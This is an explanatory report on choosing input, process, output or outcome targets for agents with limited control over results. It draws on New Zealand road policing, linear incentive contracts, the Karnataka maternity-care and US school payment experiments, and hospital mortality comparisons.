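# Input, process and output targets versus outcome targets for actors with limited control over results

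## Inputs, processes, outputs and outcomes

A performance target is a level of a measured quantity that an organisation must reach, usually by a stated date. Governments set targets for police forces, hospitals and schools, regulators set them for firms, and companies set them for themselves. Writers on public management commonly divide the quantities measured into four kinds. An *input* is a resource committed to a task, such as money, staff or computing power. A *process* is the set of steps, reviews and procedures people follow to do the work. An *output* is what the organisation itself delivers, such as an inspection or a completed test. An *outcome* is the effect in the world that the work is meant to bring about, such as fewer deaths.

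A police force can decide how many drivers it stops this month, but not how many people die in crashes, which is what the public cares about. Most disputes over where to set a target come from that mismatch.

Road policing in New Zealand illustrates inputs, processes, outputs and outcomes with figures for each. The country's transport agency, NZTA, pays the police for traffic work under a three-year plan. NZTA's *Road Policing Investment Programme 2024–2027* (2024) describes what the money pays for and the results it should produce.

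| Kind of quantity | In New Zealand road policing |
|---|---|
| Input | NZ$1.335 billion over three years; at least 1,070 officers who spend 90% or more of their time on road policing |
| Process | Directed patrols, planned operations, visible patrols at key times |
| Output | 3.3 million breath tests and 430,000 officer-issued speeding offences a year |
| Surrogate outcome | Mean speed of traffic |
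| Outcome | Deaths and serious injuries (341 and 2,442 in 2023) |

Mean speed is a *surrogate outcome*, a measurable quantity nearer to the actor that stands in for the outcome because people believe it predicts the outcome. According to New Zealand Police (2022), fatal crash risk falls by 6% for every 1 km/h reduction in mean speed across the network, which could mean 18 fewer deaths at the death rate of the time. Speed responds sooner than the death count and provides far more data, so it is useful to monitor. However, its usefulness depends on the 6% relation holding. If patrols slowed traffic mainly on roads where few people crash, mean speed would fall but the number of deaths would hardly change.

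For a company that trains an AI model, the computing power it sets aside for safety testing is an input, its review before release is a process, a completed evaluation or an installed safeguard is an output, and the harm people suffer because of the model is an outcome. The share of dangerous requests the model refuses in a test is a surrogate outcome.

### Why control weakens along the chain

Economists call the party that sets a target the *principal* and the party that must meet it the *agent*. Here NZTA is the principal and the police are the agent. The *production function* is the relation between what the agent does and the outcome that follows. In its barest form:

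deaths = f(police work, other people's conduct, chance)

*Controllability* is how far the agent's own conduct, rather than chance or other people, determines the measured quantity. Police work almost entirely determines the number of breath tests done, whereas deaths also depend heavily on chance and other people.

Other organisations also affect the results. NZTA points to the agencies responsible for safer vehicles, drivers and roads, and to fuel prices, which no road agency sets. Researchers have found the same problem with outcome measures in other fields. *Measuring Outcomes* (Boll and Oats, 2014), a literature review for tax authorities, found it in health care, where nutrition, lifestyle and poverty affect people's health along with the quality of their treatment.

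Outcomes also depend on the people whose behaviour the work is supposed to change. A speed patrol saves lives only if drivers slow down. In *Why Measure Performance*, Behn (2003) describes citizens as converting an agency's outputs into outcomes. One of his examples is the fire service, which can teach fire prevention to householders who may or may not act on it. Boll and Oats cite a study of Welsh outcome agreements in which meeting recycling targets depended on residents' willingness to sort their rubbish. According to that study, managers "may as well sit back and see if their numbers come up" where outside influences are strong enough.

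Chance affects outcomes more than people tend to expect, as road deaths show. Suppose police work lowers the mean speed by 1 km/h and the 6% figure is right. In a country with about 300 road deaths a year, that would save 18 lives. But a count of independent rare events that averages 300 has a standard deviation of about 17, the square root of 300, and road deaths vary more than that because some crashes kill several people at once. A real success by the police would therefore reduce deaths by about as much as an ordinary lucky year. Chance variation is relatively larger over shorter periods. New Zealand Police's *Holiday road toll drops for a second year in a row* (2026) gives 22, 15 and 7 deaths for three successive Christmas holidays. The police said only that enforcement was likely to have played a part, and such numbers can't support a much stronger claim.

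The last difficulty is delay. It is mostly not a problem in road safety, because crash deaths follow quickly on the driving that causes them, but it is in schools. Behn's example of a school outcome is an adult who holds a productive job and behaves as a responsible citizen. By the time anyone can measure that, the teaching happened decades ago and the teachers can no longer adjust it, so society uses test scores instead. Behn calls these outputs, but under the definitions above they fit better as a surrogate outcome, because the school delivers only the teaching and the pupil also has a large influence on the score.

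Outputs can also be outside the agent's control. An officer can breath-test a sober driver, but can issue a speeding notice only to someone who speeds. In the Otago Daily Times' *Road deaths drop but still too many* (2026), the head of road policing, Steve Greally, said that police aim for fewer speeding infringements, since that would mean drivers were keeping to the limit. But NZTA's plan sets a minimum of 430,000 a year, which police would miss if they were successful enough. For drink-driving, the plan sets a minimum for tests but none for offences found, which seems the sounder choice.

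Public interest increases along the chain because only the last item, the outcome, matters to people for its own sake. NZTA estimates the social cost of road deaths and serious injuries in 2023 at about NZ$7.76 billion. A breath test of a sober driver, by itself, slightly inconveniences the driver and costs the state a little money. People value it only because they believe that enough such tests keep drunk people from driving.

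### Outputs as a theory about outcomes

In *Measure Outputs*, Robert Behn (2004), a lecturer in public management at Harvard, disagrees with the advice, often given to government managers, to measure only outcomes. He argues that public agencies and their employees produce outputs, not outcomes, and that these outputs contribute to outcomes mostly indirectly. A health agency wants healthier citizens, but few of its staff will be motivated by the thought that hypertension might be a few per cent lower in twenty years. To motivate employees, a manager has to count what employees produce and compare it with a production target, soon enough for them to change course.

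The manager must first choose which output to count, which Behn considers the hard part. Vaccination is a rare easy case because, by his figure, an injection gives a child a 95% chance of immunity, so a count of injections is nearly a count of protected children. In most public work, the link between output and outcome is weaker. An agency that counsels people at risk of hypertension, and counts the people counselled, assumes that counselling lowers blood pressure more than the other things it could have done with the money. A choice of strategy therefore rests on a theory of cause and effect, which only outcome data can test. If outputs rise but outcomes do not change, Behn wants managers to reconsider the strategy.

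So the argument for output targets includes an argument for measuring outcomes, and it leaves some room for outcome targets too. Behn says that once output targets have improved an agency's own work, an outcome target can push its people to find outside partners whose activities affect the result more directly.

One of Behn's own examples fits his argument badly. He cites Compstat, the New York Police Department's system for sending fresh crime data to its commanders, as a famous case of motivation by targets. But crime is an outcome, and it depends on offenders, victims and the economy as well as on the police. Compstat provided its data quickly, which suggests that fast feedback may explain some of the motivation Behn attributes to control, and that outcomes visible within days can motivate people in a way that outcomes that take decades cannot.

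### Setting a target, monitoring, and evaluating

Behn lists eight purposes for which managers measure performance and argues that no single measure serves them all. Three uses matter most when choosing targets: attaching consequences to a number, monitoring it, and finding out whether a programme works.

*A target with consequences* is one where the agent's result against the target affects what happens to the agent. For example, Greater Auckland (2024) quoted the New Zealand transport minister's announcement that NZ$72 million of police funding over three years would depend on results against speed, alcohol and drug enforcement targets. Sherwood (2026), in *Police say staff probe into additional irregular breath tests 'impractical'*, reported that after the discovery of falsely or erroneously recorded breath tests, NZTA held back NZ$12 million until it was satisfied that the police had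 met their targets. An independent analysis found 42,678 irregular tests. Excluding those, the police had still done 3,178,981 tests in the nine months to March 2026, 28% more than the target, and NZTA authorised NZ$18 million.

*Monitoring* means tracking a number with no reward or penalty tied to it. NZTA monitors mean speed and the numbers of deaths and serious injuries. It tracks whether they rise or fall, from a 2018 baseline where possible, but sets no target for the police. It says this is because the police have limited control over these measures, which too many things other than road policing affect.

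Britain's government combines the two differently. The Department for Transport's *Road Safety Strategy* (2026) sets an outcome target of a 65% cut in the number of people killed or seriously injured on Great Britain's roads by 2035. It also lists 17 indicators to monitor. Fourteen are "lagging", meaning the data exist only after people have been hurt. The three "leading" ones cover drivers' compliance with speed limits, seat-belt use by front-seat occupants, and drivers' phone use. The strategy describes the national target as a shared aim for all partners, including councils and police forces, which differs from making one agency's funding conditional on it.

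*Evaluation* estimates the difference the programme made, which is the gap between the actual outcome and the outcome that would have followed without it. Monitoring cannot measure this gap because it records only the actual outcome. Figures from New Zealand illustrate the distinction. *Outcomes of an intensive traffic enforcement operation in New Zealand 2025* (2026) reports that breath tests rose from 2.1 million in 2022 to 4.1 million in 2024 and officer-issued speed notices from 326,000 to 461,000, while the death rate fell to a record low of 5.9 per billion vehicle-kilometres. Annual deaths fell from 342 in 2023 to 292 in 2024 and 272 in 2025. Greally credited the fall in large part to the police's focus on open roads.

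He may be right. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a drop of 70 deaths over two years, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of enforcement from the other causes that NZTA lists. Deaths then rose. By 9 July 2026, 175 people had died on the roads that year, compared with 166 in the same period of 2025, according to New Zealand Police's *Police urge drivers to reflect on safe choices this Matariki weekend* (2026). This came after the nine months in which the police had beaten their testing target by more than a quarter. Chance alone easily produces a difference of nine between two counts of that size, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the tests had stopped working, and it would have been a worse mistake to cut police funding because of the rise.

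The death count is thus a poor basis for paying the police, but nobody could judge the programme without it. Agencies often make the mistake of no longer collecting data on an outcome once someone has shown, correctly, that they do not control it. Rajala, Laihonen and Vakkuri (2017), in *Shifting from Output to Outcome*, reviewed the arguments in public management and found several that encourage politicians and managers to stay with outputs and ignore outcomes. Lack of control is a reason not to penalise an agency for an outcome, but the outcome is still worth measuring. If anything, an evaluation has more to find out when the link between output and outcome is weaker.

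In practice, the uses are hard to separate. Behn warns that others can and will use almost any performance measure to judge an agency, whatever its original purpose. Even if a minister promises to use road death figures only for monitoring, a newspaper can still publish them as a measure of police performance.

### The same words in other fields

The terms above are the usual ones in public management, but "output" can mean something different in other fields. In the economics of contracts, it often means the result that the principal cares about and the agent only partly controls, such as the harvest on a tenant's farm, which this report would call an outcome. Some scholars of regulation use the word in the same way. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output stages, and their "social outputs" include a clean environment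 and the safety of workers. The rules they describe as intervening at the output stage require a result in the world, and a public manager would call those rules outcome-based.

Some people also define a unit of public sector output by the outcome it achieves, so that a lesson counts only if the pupil reaches a certain standard. *The Output Concept and Public Sector Services* argues that for most public services this definition is flawed and could have bad effects on behaviour, and that outcomes should be measured separately. In the road case, for example, nobody could say how many breath tests the police had done if a test counted as "delivered" only when it prevented a crash.

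## How much an outcome should count when the actor only partly controls it

The New Zealand police have some influence on the number of road deaths, but NZTA ties none of their funding to it. A reward can also depend on an outcome heavily or only slightly, and economists who study contracts have a simple model of how strong the link should be. In that model, the weight on an outcome should shrink as luck and other people matter more, but it seldom falls to zero.

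### The linear contract

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel Prize lecture, works through a model with one principal, one agent and one measured outcome. The agent chooses a level of effort, e, which the principal cannot see. Effort means anything costly that the agent does towards the goal, such as planning patrols more carefully. The outcome is

y = e + noise

The noise stands for everything else that affects the outcome. It averages zero and has variance s², the square of its standard deviation. A higher y is better, so in road policing y could be the number of deaths prevented. The principal pays

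reward = a + b·y

where a is a fixed sum and b is the weight on the outcome. At b = 0 the agent has a plain salary. At b = 1 the agent keeps the full value of every improvement and bears the full cost of bad luck.

Suppose effort costs the agent e²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before. The agent then chooses e to maximize a + b·e − e²/2, which gives e = b, so doubling the weight b doubles the effort.

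A larger weight also makes the agent's reward depend more on luck. The noise gives the reward a variance of b²s², and an agent who dislikes risk would accept a guaranteed sum smaller than the expected reward. Under the model's assumptions, the difference is ½·r·b²·s², where r measures how much the agent dislikes risk. The principal bears this cost, because an agent with other options will accept the contract only if the fixed pay makes up for the risk.

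The best weight is the one that gives the two parties the most to share, after subtracting the costs of effort and risk. Since e = b, that joint gain is

b − b²/2 − ½·r·b²·s²

Its slope is 1 − b − r·b·s², and the gain is largest where the slope is zero:

b = 1/(1 + r·s²)

With r = 1, the best weight b is 0.8 when the noise has variance 0.25 and 0.2 when the variance is 4. The joint gain at the best weight is b/2, so it falls from 0.4 to 0.1. It would be 0.5 if the principal could see effort directly. A principal who ignored the noise and set b at 1 when the variance was 4 would produce a joint loss of 1.5, which is much worse than offering no incentive.

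These variances matter only relative to what effort can achieve. In the earlier road example, suppose full police effort would save 18 lives in a country with 300 deaths a year. If chance were the only noise, the variance would be 300 in lives and 300/18², or about 0.9, in the model's units, and the best weight would be about 0.5. If fuel prices, weather and vehicle safety also moved the yearly count by a standard deviation of 30 lives, the variance would be about 3.7 in the model's units and the best weight about 0.2. Nobody knows the true r for a police force, so these figures illustrate the size of the effect but can't be used to set an actual budget.

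The model also needs adapting for public bodies and regulated firms. A police force that loses money after an unlucky year has to cut patrols, so risk matters because it harms the public, not because the force worries about it as an employee with a mortgage does. A regulated firm often cannot refuse the contract, so the regulator need not compensate it for risk, but the firm's owners, staff or customers still bear that risk.

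Most official targets are also thresholds, with a consequence for missing them, while the reward in the model is linear, rising steadily with the outcome. Holmström gives a reason to prefer a linear reward. A salesperson who has already met a monthly target, or has no hope of meeting it, can hold sales back for the next month. Under a linear reward, each sale is worth the same whenever it is made, so the salesperson gains nothing by waiting. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that a linear reward is best in a model where the agent can adjust effort as results come in. For a threshold target, the formula is a better guide to how much should be at stake than to how the reward or penalty should be structured.

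### Adding a measure of the work itself

Suppose the principal can also measure the process, for example by having an auditor score how well the police plan and run their patrols. The score equals effort plus noise of variance 0.5, which is independent of the noise of variance 4 in the outcome. The reward is now a + b₁·(outcome) + b₂·(score), and the agent's effort is b₁ + b₂. With r = 1, the risk costs the agent ½·(4b₁² + 0.5b₂²).

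For any given total weight, risk is lowest when each measure's weight is inversely proportional to its variance, so the score gets eight times the weight of the outcome. Combined this way, the two measures are equivalent to a single measure with variance 1/(1/4 + 1/0.5), or about 0.44. The best total weight is then 1/(1 + 0.44), or about 0.69, of which the outcome gets about 0.08.

| Reward depends on | Weight on process | Weight on outcome | Joint gain (0.5 at most) |
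|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, variance 0.25 | none | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| Outcome only, variance 4 | none | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Process score only, variance 0.5 | 0.667 | none | 0.333 |
| Process score and outcome of variance 4 | 0.615 | 0.077 | 0.346 |

A principal who has only the noisy outcome gains a great deal by adding the process score. Adding the outcome to the score raises the joint gain by only about 4%. If collecting outcome data reliable enough to base payments on cost more than that increase, the principal would do better to leave the outcome out of the reward. The weight on the outcome would also fall to zero if the score had no noise, since the principal would then know the agent's effort exactly.

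### Controllability and informativeness

In accounting, the controllability principle holds that people and organisations should answer only for things they can influence, as defined in *What is controllability in municipality governance?* (Stockholm School of Economics). Accounting researchers have long studied the principle, including Antle and Demski in *The Controllability Principle in Responsibility Accounting* (1988). NZTA follows it by setting the police no target for deaths.

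Whether the rule allows police to be given a target for road deaths depends on how strictly "influence" is read. Police influence road deaths, so a loose reading allows the target, but a strict reading forbids it because it limits people's responsibility to results they directly control. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Chua, Graaf and Kraus (2026), in *What Is This Thing Called Controllability?*, followed Swedish municipalities over several years as they redesigned their quality measures, and what counted as controllable kept changing.

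Holmström proved in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) that an extra measure can improve a contract exactly when it carries information about the agent's effort that the existing measures lack. Economists call this the *informativeness principle*. Such a measure has value however noisy it is, because the principal can give a very noisy measure a very small weight. The outcome therefore keeps a weight of 0.08 in the calculation above, whereas the strict controllability rule would set it to zero.

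The two rules also differ over facts that the agent cannot control at all. In one of Holmström's examples, a repairman looks after some components of a machine, but the machine can also fail because of a component he cannot influence. The contract works better if the owner finds out which component failed and pays the repairman more when it was not one of his.

The results of other agents can serve the same purpose. Suppose one police district's outcome has a variance of 4, of which 3 comes from weather and fuel prices that affect the neighbouring district equally, and 1 comes from local luck. The neighbour's local luck also has a variance of 1. If the principal subtracts three-quarters of the neighbour's result before judging the district, the variance falls from 4 to 1.75, and the best weight on the adjusted outcome rises from 0.2 to 0.36. The district does not control its neighbour's roads,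 but the comparison makes its own results a better guide to its effort. Holmström concludes that the controllability principle, properly read, means paying people on the most informative measure available. He also warns that comparing people who work together can discourage cooperation.

Under the informativeness principle, a contract should sometimes leave out an outcome. If a householder's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes, the size of the loss adds no information about the precautions. The best insurance contract then has the householder pay a fixed amount for any burglary and covers the rest. By the same reasoning, if an agency can prevent accidents but cannot affect how severe they are, its target should count accidents and leave out severity, even though the public cares a great deal about it.

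*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) reports that economists regard the principle as perhaps the most robust result in this field. The original proof needs a technical assumption, which the 2018 paper removes by changing the condition. Two limits that Holmström himself stated matter more for setting targets. First, the theorem establishes that information has some value but not how much, and the value can be small, as with the 4% gain above. Second, the theorem assumes that the principal can write any contract. If only simple forms are available, such as a pass mark, an informative measure may not help. *A teaching note on the controllability "Principle" and performance measurement* gives numerical examples of a related problem, in which a measure of an intermediate task carries information about what employees did but is still no use in evaluating them.

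Holmström also describes an arrangement in which the principal investigates the agent's conduct only when the outcome is bad enough. For example, a run of deaths on one road would lead to an inquiry into the patrols there, and the police would face consequences mainly for what the inquiry found. This suits cases where process information is good but expensive to collect.

Defenders of the strict rule also argue that people lose motivation and suffer stress when managers judge them on things they cannot control. The evidence on this is mixed. Goizueta Business School's *Managers' performance measures and their work behavior* describes a survey of 432 managers by Karl Schuhmacher and three co-authors, who argue that less controllable measures can also have positive effects. Such a survey cannot easily separate the effects of the measures from the effects of the kinds of job in which firms use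 them.

### When a controllable measure is a bad one

In the calculations so far, the process score rises only when the agent does something that improves the outcome. Real scores also rise for other reasons. Suppose the agent can put effort into useful work or paperwork, and the cost of each is half the square of the effort put into it. The score counts both equally and has no noise, so the agent controls it completely. The outcome depends only on the useful work.

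With weight b on the score, the agent puts b into useful work and b into paperwork. The joint gain, b − b², peaks at 0.25 when b = 0.5. At b = 1 the gain is zero, because the total cost of the two efforts equals the value of the useful work. So the best weight on a perfectly controllable measure can be well below 1 even when no one bears any risk. Holmström's real example is Wells Fargo, a bank whose staff opened accounts without customers' knowledge to meet sales goals.

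The flawed score can still be a better measure than the outcome, even though half the effort it produces is wasted. When the outcome has a variance of 4, using it alone gave a joint gain of only 0.10. The two measures are equally good when the variance is 1, and below that the outcome is better. Using both is better than using either alone. At variance 4, the best weights are 0.44 on the score and 0.11 on the outcome, for a joint gain of 0.28. The outcome now deserves some weight because it rewards only the useful work, even though the score has no noise.

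Tasks can also compete for the agent's time. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied agents who have several tasks, some easy to measure and some hard. If the principal pays for the easy task, the agent gives up some of that pay by spending time on the hard one. If a police force earned money for each breath test and nothing for investigating crashes, it would have a reason to move officers from crashes to tests. The principal can respond by paying for the hard task too, even if the measure is poor, or by paying less for the easy one.

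In the extreme case, an essential task can't be measured at all, and every hour spent on the measurable task is an hour taken from it. The best reward for the measurable task is then zero, however accurately the principal can measure it. Holmström and Milgrom use this result to explain why employers pay fixed wages even where good measures of performance exist. The result assumes that the agent will do some work without a reward for performance, which seems reasonable for most doctors, teachers and police officers.

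The argument counts against the controllability principle more directly than the informativeness principle does. Employees like to answer for quantities they control, such as costs, but Holmström points out that these are often only part of what the employer wants, and rewarding them strongly then does harm. He adds that an employer can give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, so that a strong reward for the first group takes no time from the second. The employer can also restrict what people do. When results are harder to measure, the employer should reward them less strongly and rely more on rules, so a firm's internal procedures partly make up for rewards it cannot safely offer.

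### Who knows which actions work

Anyone who sets a process target has to decide which actions to reward, and may choose badly. Prendergast (2002) based an argument for outcome rewards on this problem in *The Tenuous Trade-off between Risk and Incentives*. He began by noting that under the linear model's formula, b = 1/(1 + r·s²), rewards for results should be weaker in more uncertain settings. Researchers had found little evidence of that pattern, and the data suggested that rewards were stronger in those settings.

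Prendergast's explanation is that uncertainty also affects who makes the decisions. In a stable setting the firm knows what its workers should do, so it assigns tasks and checks that they do them. In an uncertain setting it knows less, so it leaves the choice to them and pays for results to keep them from misusing that freedom. Michael Raith (2008), in *Specific Knowledge and Performance Measurement*, likewise favours rewarding results where the agent knows more than the principal about what different actions will achieve.

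A small extension of the model shows how ignorant the principal must be for this to matter. Suppose only one of several strategies works in a given place, and the principal picks it with probability q and can enforce it perfectly. The expected benefit of effort is then q·e, the best effort to demand is q, and the joint gain is q²/2. If the principal instead pays for the outcome and lets an agent who knows the right strategy choose it, the gain is b/2. Paying for the outcome is better when q² is less than b, which means q below about 0.45 at variance 4 and below about 0.89 at variance 0.25. When outcomes are very noisy, the principal should prescribe the work if they are usually right about the strategy, but should still pay for results if they are mostly guessing.

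All of this assumes that the agent knows which strategy works. If the agent doesn't know either, paying for outcomes loses its advantage, and the outcomes are still noisy. *Multitasking, Learning, and Incentives* (Fryer and Holden, 2012) models a principal who knows how actions produce results and an agent who has to learn this by trying, which is the opposite of Prendergast's case. Fryer and Holden compared the model with an experiment in fifty Houston schools that paid pupils, parents and teachers for specific activities. They found that the data fitted the model's main predictions, but said that other explanations were possible.

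### Paying for guidelines or for health in Karnataka

In *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2019) compared the two kinds of payment in an experiment with private maternity-care providers in rural Karnataka, India, between 2012 and 2014. Their "input" contract paid for what this report calls process, and their "output" contract paid for what it calls outcomes.

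The researchers assigned providers to three groups at random, and 135 stayed to the end:

- 38 providers could earn money for following World Health Organization guidelines in five areas of care. In childbirth care, for example, they earned 750 rupees for each percentage point of recommended care above 65%.
- 53 providers could earn money for low rates of post-partum haemorrhage (heavy bleeding after birth), pre-eclampsia (a disorder of pregnancy involving high blood pressure), sepsis and newborn death. They earned 850 rupees for each percentage point by which haemorrhage was below 35%.
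- 44 providers received the same guidelines and the same small fee for taking part, but no payment for performance.

Both contracts had the same maximum payment of about 150,000 rupees, slightly more than 15% of a specialist's yearly salary. The researchers measured care and health by interviewing 2,895 mothers, most within three weeks of the birth, so they did not rely on the providers' own reports.

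In the control group, 36.5% of mothers had a haemorrhage. The rate was 8.4 percentage points lower where providers were paid for following guidelines and 7.4 points lower where they were paid for results. The two effects are statistically indistinguishable, and Mohanan and colleagues summarise both as a fall of about 21%. Neither contract clearly changed the rates of pre-eclampsia, sepsis or newborn death. Haemorrhage was the outcome providers could most affect during a birth. They can do little to prevent pre-eclampsia, and 99% of providers in the control group already wore gloves, a main protection against sepsis.

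How the guideline payments worked is less clear. Providers who received them did not score measurably better in any of the five areas of care that the contract rewarded. Mohanan and colleagues point out that providers in both paid groups were about 7 percentage points more likely to stock drugs that reduce bleeding. That estimate is only weakly significant, but the change would explain why haemorrhage fell while the broad scores did not measurably improve.

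The average payment was 13,850 rupees under the contract for following guidelines and 56,812 rupees under the contract for results. Mohanan and colleagues suggest that the gap may include compensation for risk, but the providers did not bargain over the rates, which the researchers had set in advance to fit a budget. Some of the money also rewarded good luck or ordinary performance. The outcome contract paid 15,000 rupees to any provider with no newborn deaths. In the control group 1.2% of newborns died, and the researchers interviewed about 21 mothers per provider. At that death rate, a provider who changed nothing would collect the payment roughly 77% of the time, for an average of about 11,600 rupees, which is most of the 13,850 rupees that the guidelines contract paid on average.

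Mohanan and colleagues warn against using the costs to judge which type of contract is more efficient. They call the equal health results a convenient accident. They tested only one set of payment rates, and a less generous outcome contract might have reduced haemorrhage just as much. No group received both kinds of payment, so the experiment did not test the mixed contract that the theory generally favours.

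The study did test the argument about knowledge, and the researchers expected training to matter more when providers had to work out for themselves how to improve results. Under the outcome contract, haemorrhage rates were about 9 percentage points lower among providers with advanced obstetric training than among those without it. Trained providers were also 36 percentage points more likely to report trying new strategies than similar providers in the control group. Less qualified providers under the same contract achieved almost no reduction in haemorrhage rates. Under the guideline contract, training made no significant difference.

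This fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. The 9-point difference is significant only at the 10% level, and not even at that level once the researchers account for better equipment in the clinics of highly trained providers, although its size hardly changes. The corresponding estimate under the guideline contract was 5 points in the same direction, and the sample is too small to distinguish the two. The published version, *Different Strokes for Different Folks?* (Mohanan, Donato and colleagues, 2021), more cautiously reports only that highly qualified providers "may have performed better" when paid for results.

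The experiment also showed a sign of the multitask problem. Providers under the outcome contract gave mothers less advice about caring for newborns, while those under the guideline contract did not cut back. Both contracts covered newborn health in some way, but before the experiment about 35% of providers had rated newborn death as the hardest of the four outcomes to improve, and many blamed it on what families did at home. Paying for an outcome may not protect the work that serves it if the agent thinks the outcome can't be improved, whereas paying for the advice itself seems to have protected it here.

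### Paying pupils for work or for scores

Evidence from American schools once seemed to favour paying for activities more clearly than it does now. Fryer (2010), in *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement*, reported from experiments in more than 250 schools that paying pupils for inputs to learning raised achievement, while paying them for results did not. He suggested that pupils wanted the money but had little idea how to turn effort into better scores.

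The final version, Fryer (2011), covers 203 schools in three cities and is much more cautious. In Dallas, Fryer's team paid seven- and eight-year-olds $2 for each book they read and passed a short quiz on. In New York, it paid fourth- and seventh-graders for their scores on a series of tests, and in Chicago it paid ninth-graders for their course grades. Fryer measured the effects on separate state or standardised tests, in standard deviations of pupils' scores.

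| City | What earned money | Effect on separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Reading books | Reading +0.012, maths +0.079 |
| New York (seventh grade) | Test scores | Reading −0.031, maths +0.004 |
| Chicago | Course grades | No effect in reading or maths |

None of these effects is statistically different from zero. The one significant result came from splitting the Dallas pupils by the language of their test. Reading improved by 0.173 among those who took it in English, while the estimate for pupils in bilingual classes was a fall of 0.118, which was not statistically significant. The experiments could reliably detect only effects of 0.15 or more, so smaller benefits may exist. These could be worth having because the payments were small, with the average Dallas pupil earning $13.81.

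The results therefore give little support to the claim that paying for activities works and paying for scores fails. The cities also differed in the pupils' ages, the amounts offered and the tests used, so comparing Dallas with New York could not show which kind of payment works better, even if the effects had been larger.

A field experiment by the economist Sarojini Hirshleifer suits the question better because it compared both kinds of reward with a control group in a single study. Pupils rewarded for inputs scored 0.58 standard deviations above the control group and 0.34 above pupils rewarded for test performance, which made the input reward about twice as cost-effective. It worked especially well for pupils who put a heavy weight on the present. This suggests that input rewards work better partly because a reward for a test score comes later than the work that produces the score, and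 some people discount the delay steeply. The linear contract leaves out this cause because its reward arrives at once.

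## What becomes easier to judge when the target is what the actor does

In the linear contract, noise in an outcome is costly because the agent has to bear the risk. Noise also makes the agent harder to judge. An overseer, such as a regulator or a health authority, wants to tell good performers from bad ones early and with few mistakes. Measuring what the actor does often makes this possible much sooner than measuring outcomes, which for rare disasters may take longer than anyone's working life.

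### Two hospitals treating heart attacks

In the 1990s the Scottish Office, then the British government's department for Scotland, published death rates for hospital patients. It warned that differences in the rates were likely to reflect the patients more than their care. Many researchers hoped to correct for this by adjusting the rates for how ill the patients were. Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, calculated how well death rates would detect such differences if that adjustment were perfect.

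Mant and Hicks imagined two hospitals, A and B, each admitting 450 heart attack patients a year. The patients, ambulances, tests and definitions are identical, so only treatment and chance can make the death rates differ. Trials had shown that four kinds of drug save lives after a heart attack: aspirin, clot-dissolving drugs, beta blockers and ACE inhibitors. Mant and Hicks estimated that full use of these drugs would cut deaths from 30% of patients to 14%. Hospital A uses none of them, and hospital B uses them to some extent.

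Mant and Hicks calculated how many patients an overseer must observe before the difference shows. They required a test that would detect a real difference 80% of the time and raise a false alarm only 5% of the time if the hospitals were the same.

| Death rate at B (30% at A) | B's use of the proven treatments | Data needed if comparing deaths | Data needed if comparing treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
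| 21% | 56% | 1 year | Under two weeks (12 patients each) |
| 25% | 31% | 3 years (1,350 patients each) | About three weeks (27 patients each) |
| 29% | 6% | 73 years | 4 months |

Even the smallest of these differences matters. At 29%, hospital B saves one more life per 100 patients than hospital A, which is a larger benefit than one well-known trial found for beta blockers alone.

The difference shows up sooner in treatment than in deaths, mainly because most patients survive with or without the drugs. A gap of 31 percentage points in treatment therefore produces a gap of only 5 points in deaths. The number of patients needed to detect a gap grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so a gap six times smaller needs nearly forty times as many patients. This accounts for most of the fifty-fold difference between the 1,350 patients needed for deaths and the 27 needed for treatment.

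Some of the assumptions exaggerate how well death rates reveal differences in treatment. Mant and Hicks assumed a 30% death rate without treatment, the highest in the Scottish data, and assumed that the drugs' benefits add together. They note that only 11% of untreated patients died in the trials of aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs, which would reduce the benefit of full treatment to about 5 percentage points. With those figures, using deaths to detect the middle row's difference in treatment would take about thirteen years instead of three.

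The treatment measure also benefits from the assumption that Hospital A gives none of the drugs, which makes any use at B easier to detect. If A instead used them at 50% of the full level and B at 81%, the same method would need about 42 patients per hospital to compare treatment and about 1,000 to compare deaths, so the treatment measure's advantage would be halved but still large.

Mant and Hicks consider a different limit more serious. They counted only care that trials had shown to save lives, and left out factors such as the skill of the team that responds to cardiac arrests. If that skill varies a lot between hospitals, death rates are more useful than the table suggests, because they reflect the team's skill and a drug audit does not. A later review, *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001), concludes that outcome measures are worth improving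 only where differences in care are likely to cause large differences in outcomes and the outcome is common enough to measure. Death after a heart attack is common, yet comparing hospitals on it already takes years of data, and much of what safety regulators worry about is far rarer.

### Disasters that rarely happen

Suppose a careless firm has a 5% chance of a disaster each year and a careful firm has a 1% chance. The careless firm has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of going ten years without a disaster, and the careful firm has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰). An overseer who first thought a firm equally likely to be either kind, and then saw it go ten years without a disaster, should put the chance that it is careful at only 60%.

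Judging firms by their disasters would therefore often be wrong. Of 50 careless and 50 careful firms, about 20 careless and 5 careful ones would have a disaster within ten years. An overseer who punished those 25 would punish 5 careful firms and miss 30 careless ones. The firms' own managers have the same difficulty, since most careless firms can point to ten years without a disaster as evidence that their methods work.

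Showing that a firm is safe takes even longer. If the yearly risk were 1%, the chance of n years without a disaster would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. So it takes about 300 disaster-free firm-years to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1% a year. The number of years needed is about three divided by the yearly risk. Thirty firms could provide 300 firm-years in a decade, but their combined record would describe only their average risk, so a few dangerous firms could go unnoticed. The record would also mean little if the technology had changed during the decade.

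An inspector can find out this week whether a firm has installed a shut-off valve or trained its night shift, but cannot learn from this how much the valve and the training reduce the risk.

### Why penalties after a disaster are not enough

An overseer could make firms pay for any harm they cause instead of judging them in advance. In theory, a firm that expects to pay the full cost of a disaster will take the right precautions on its own, and it often knows its risks better than a regulator does. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell showed that this incentive is weaker when a firm might be unable to pay for all the harm or might never be sued.

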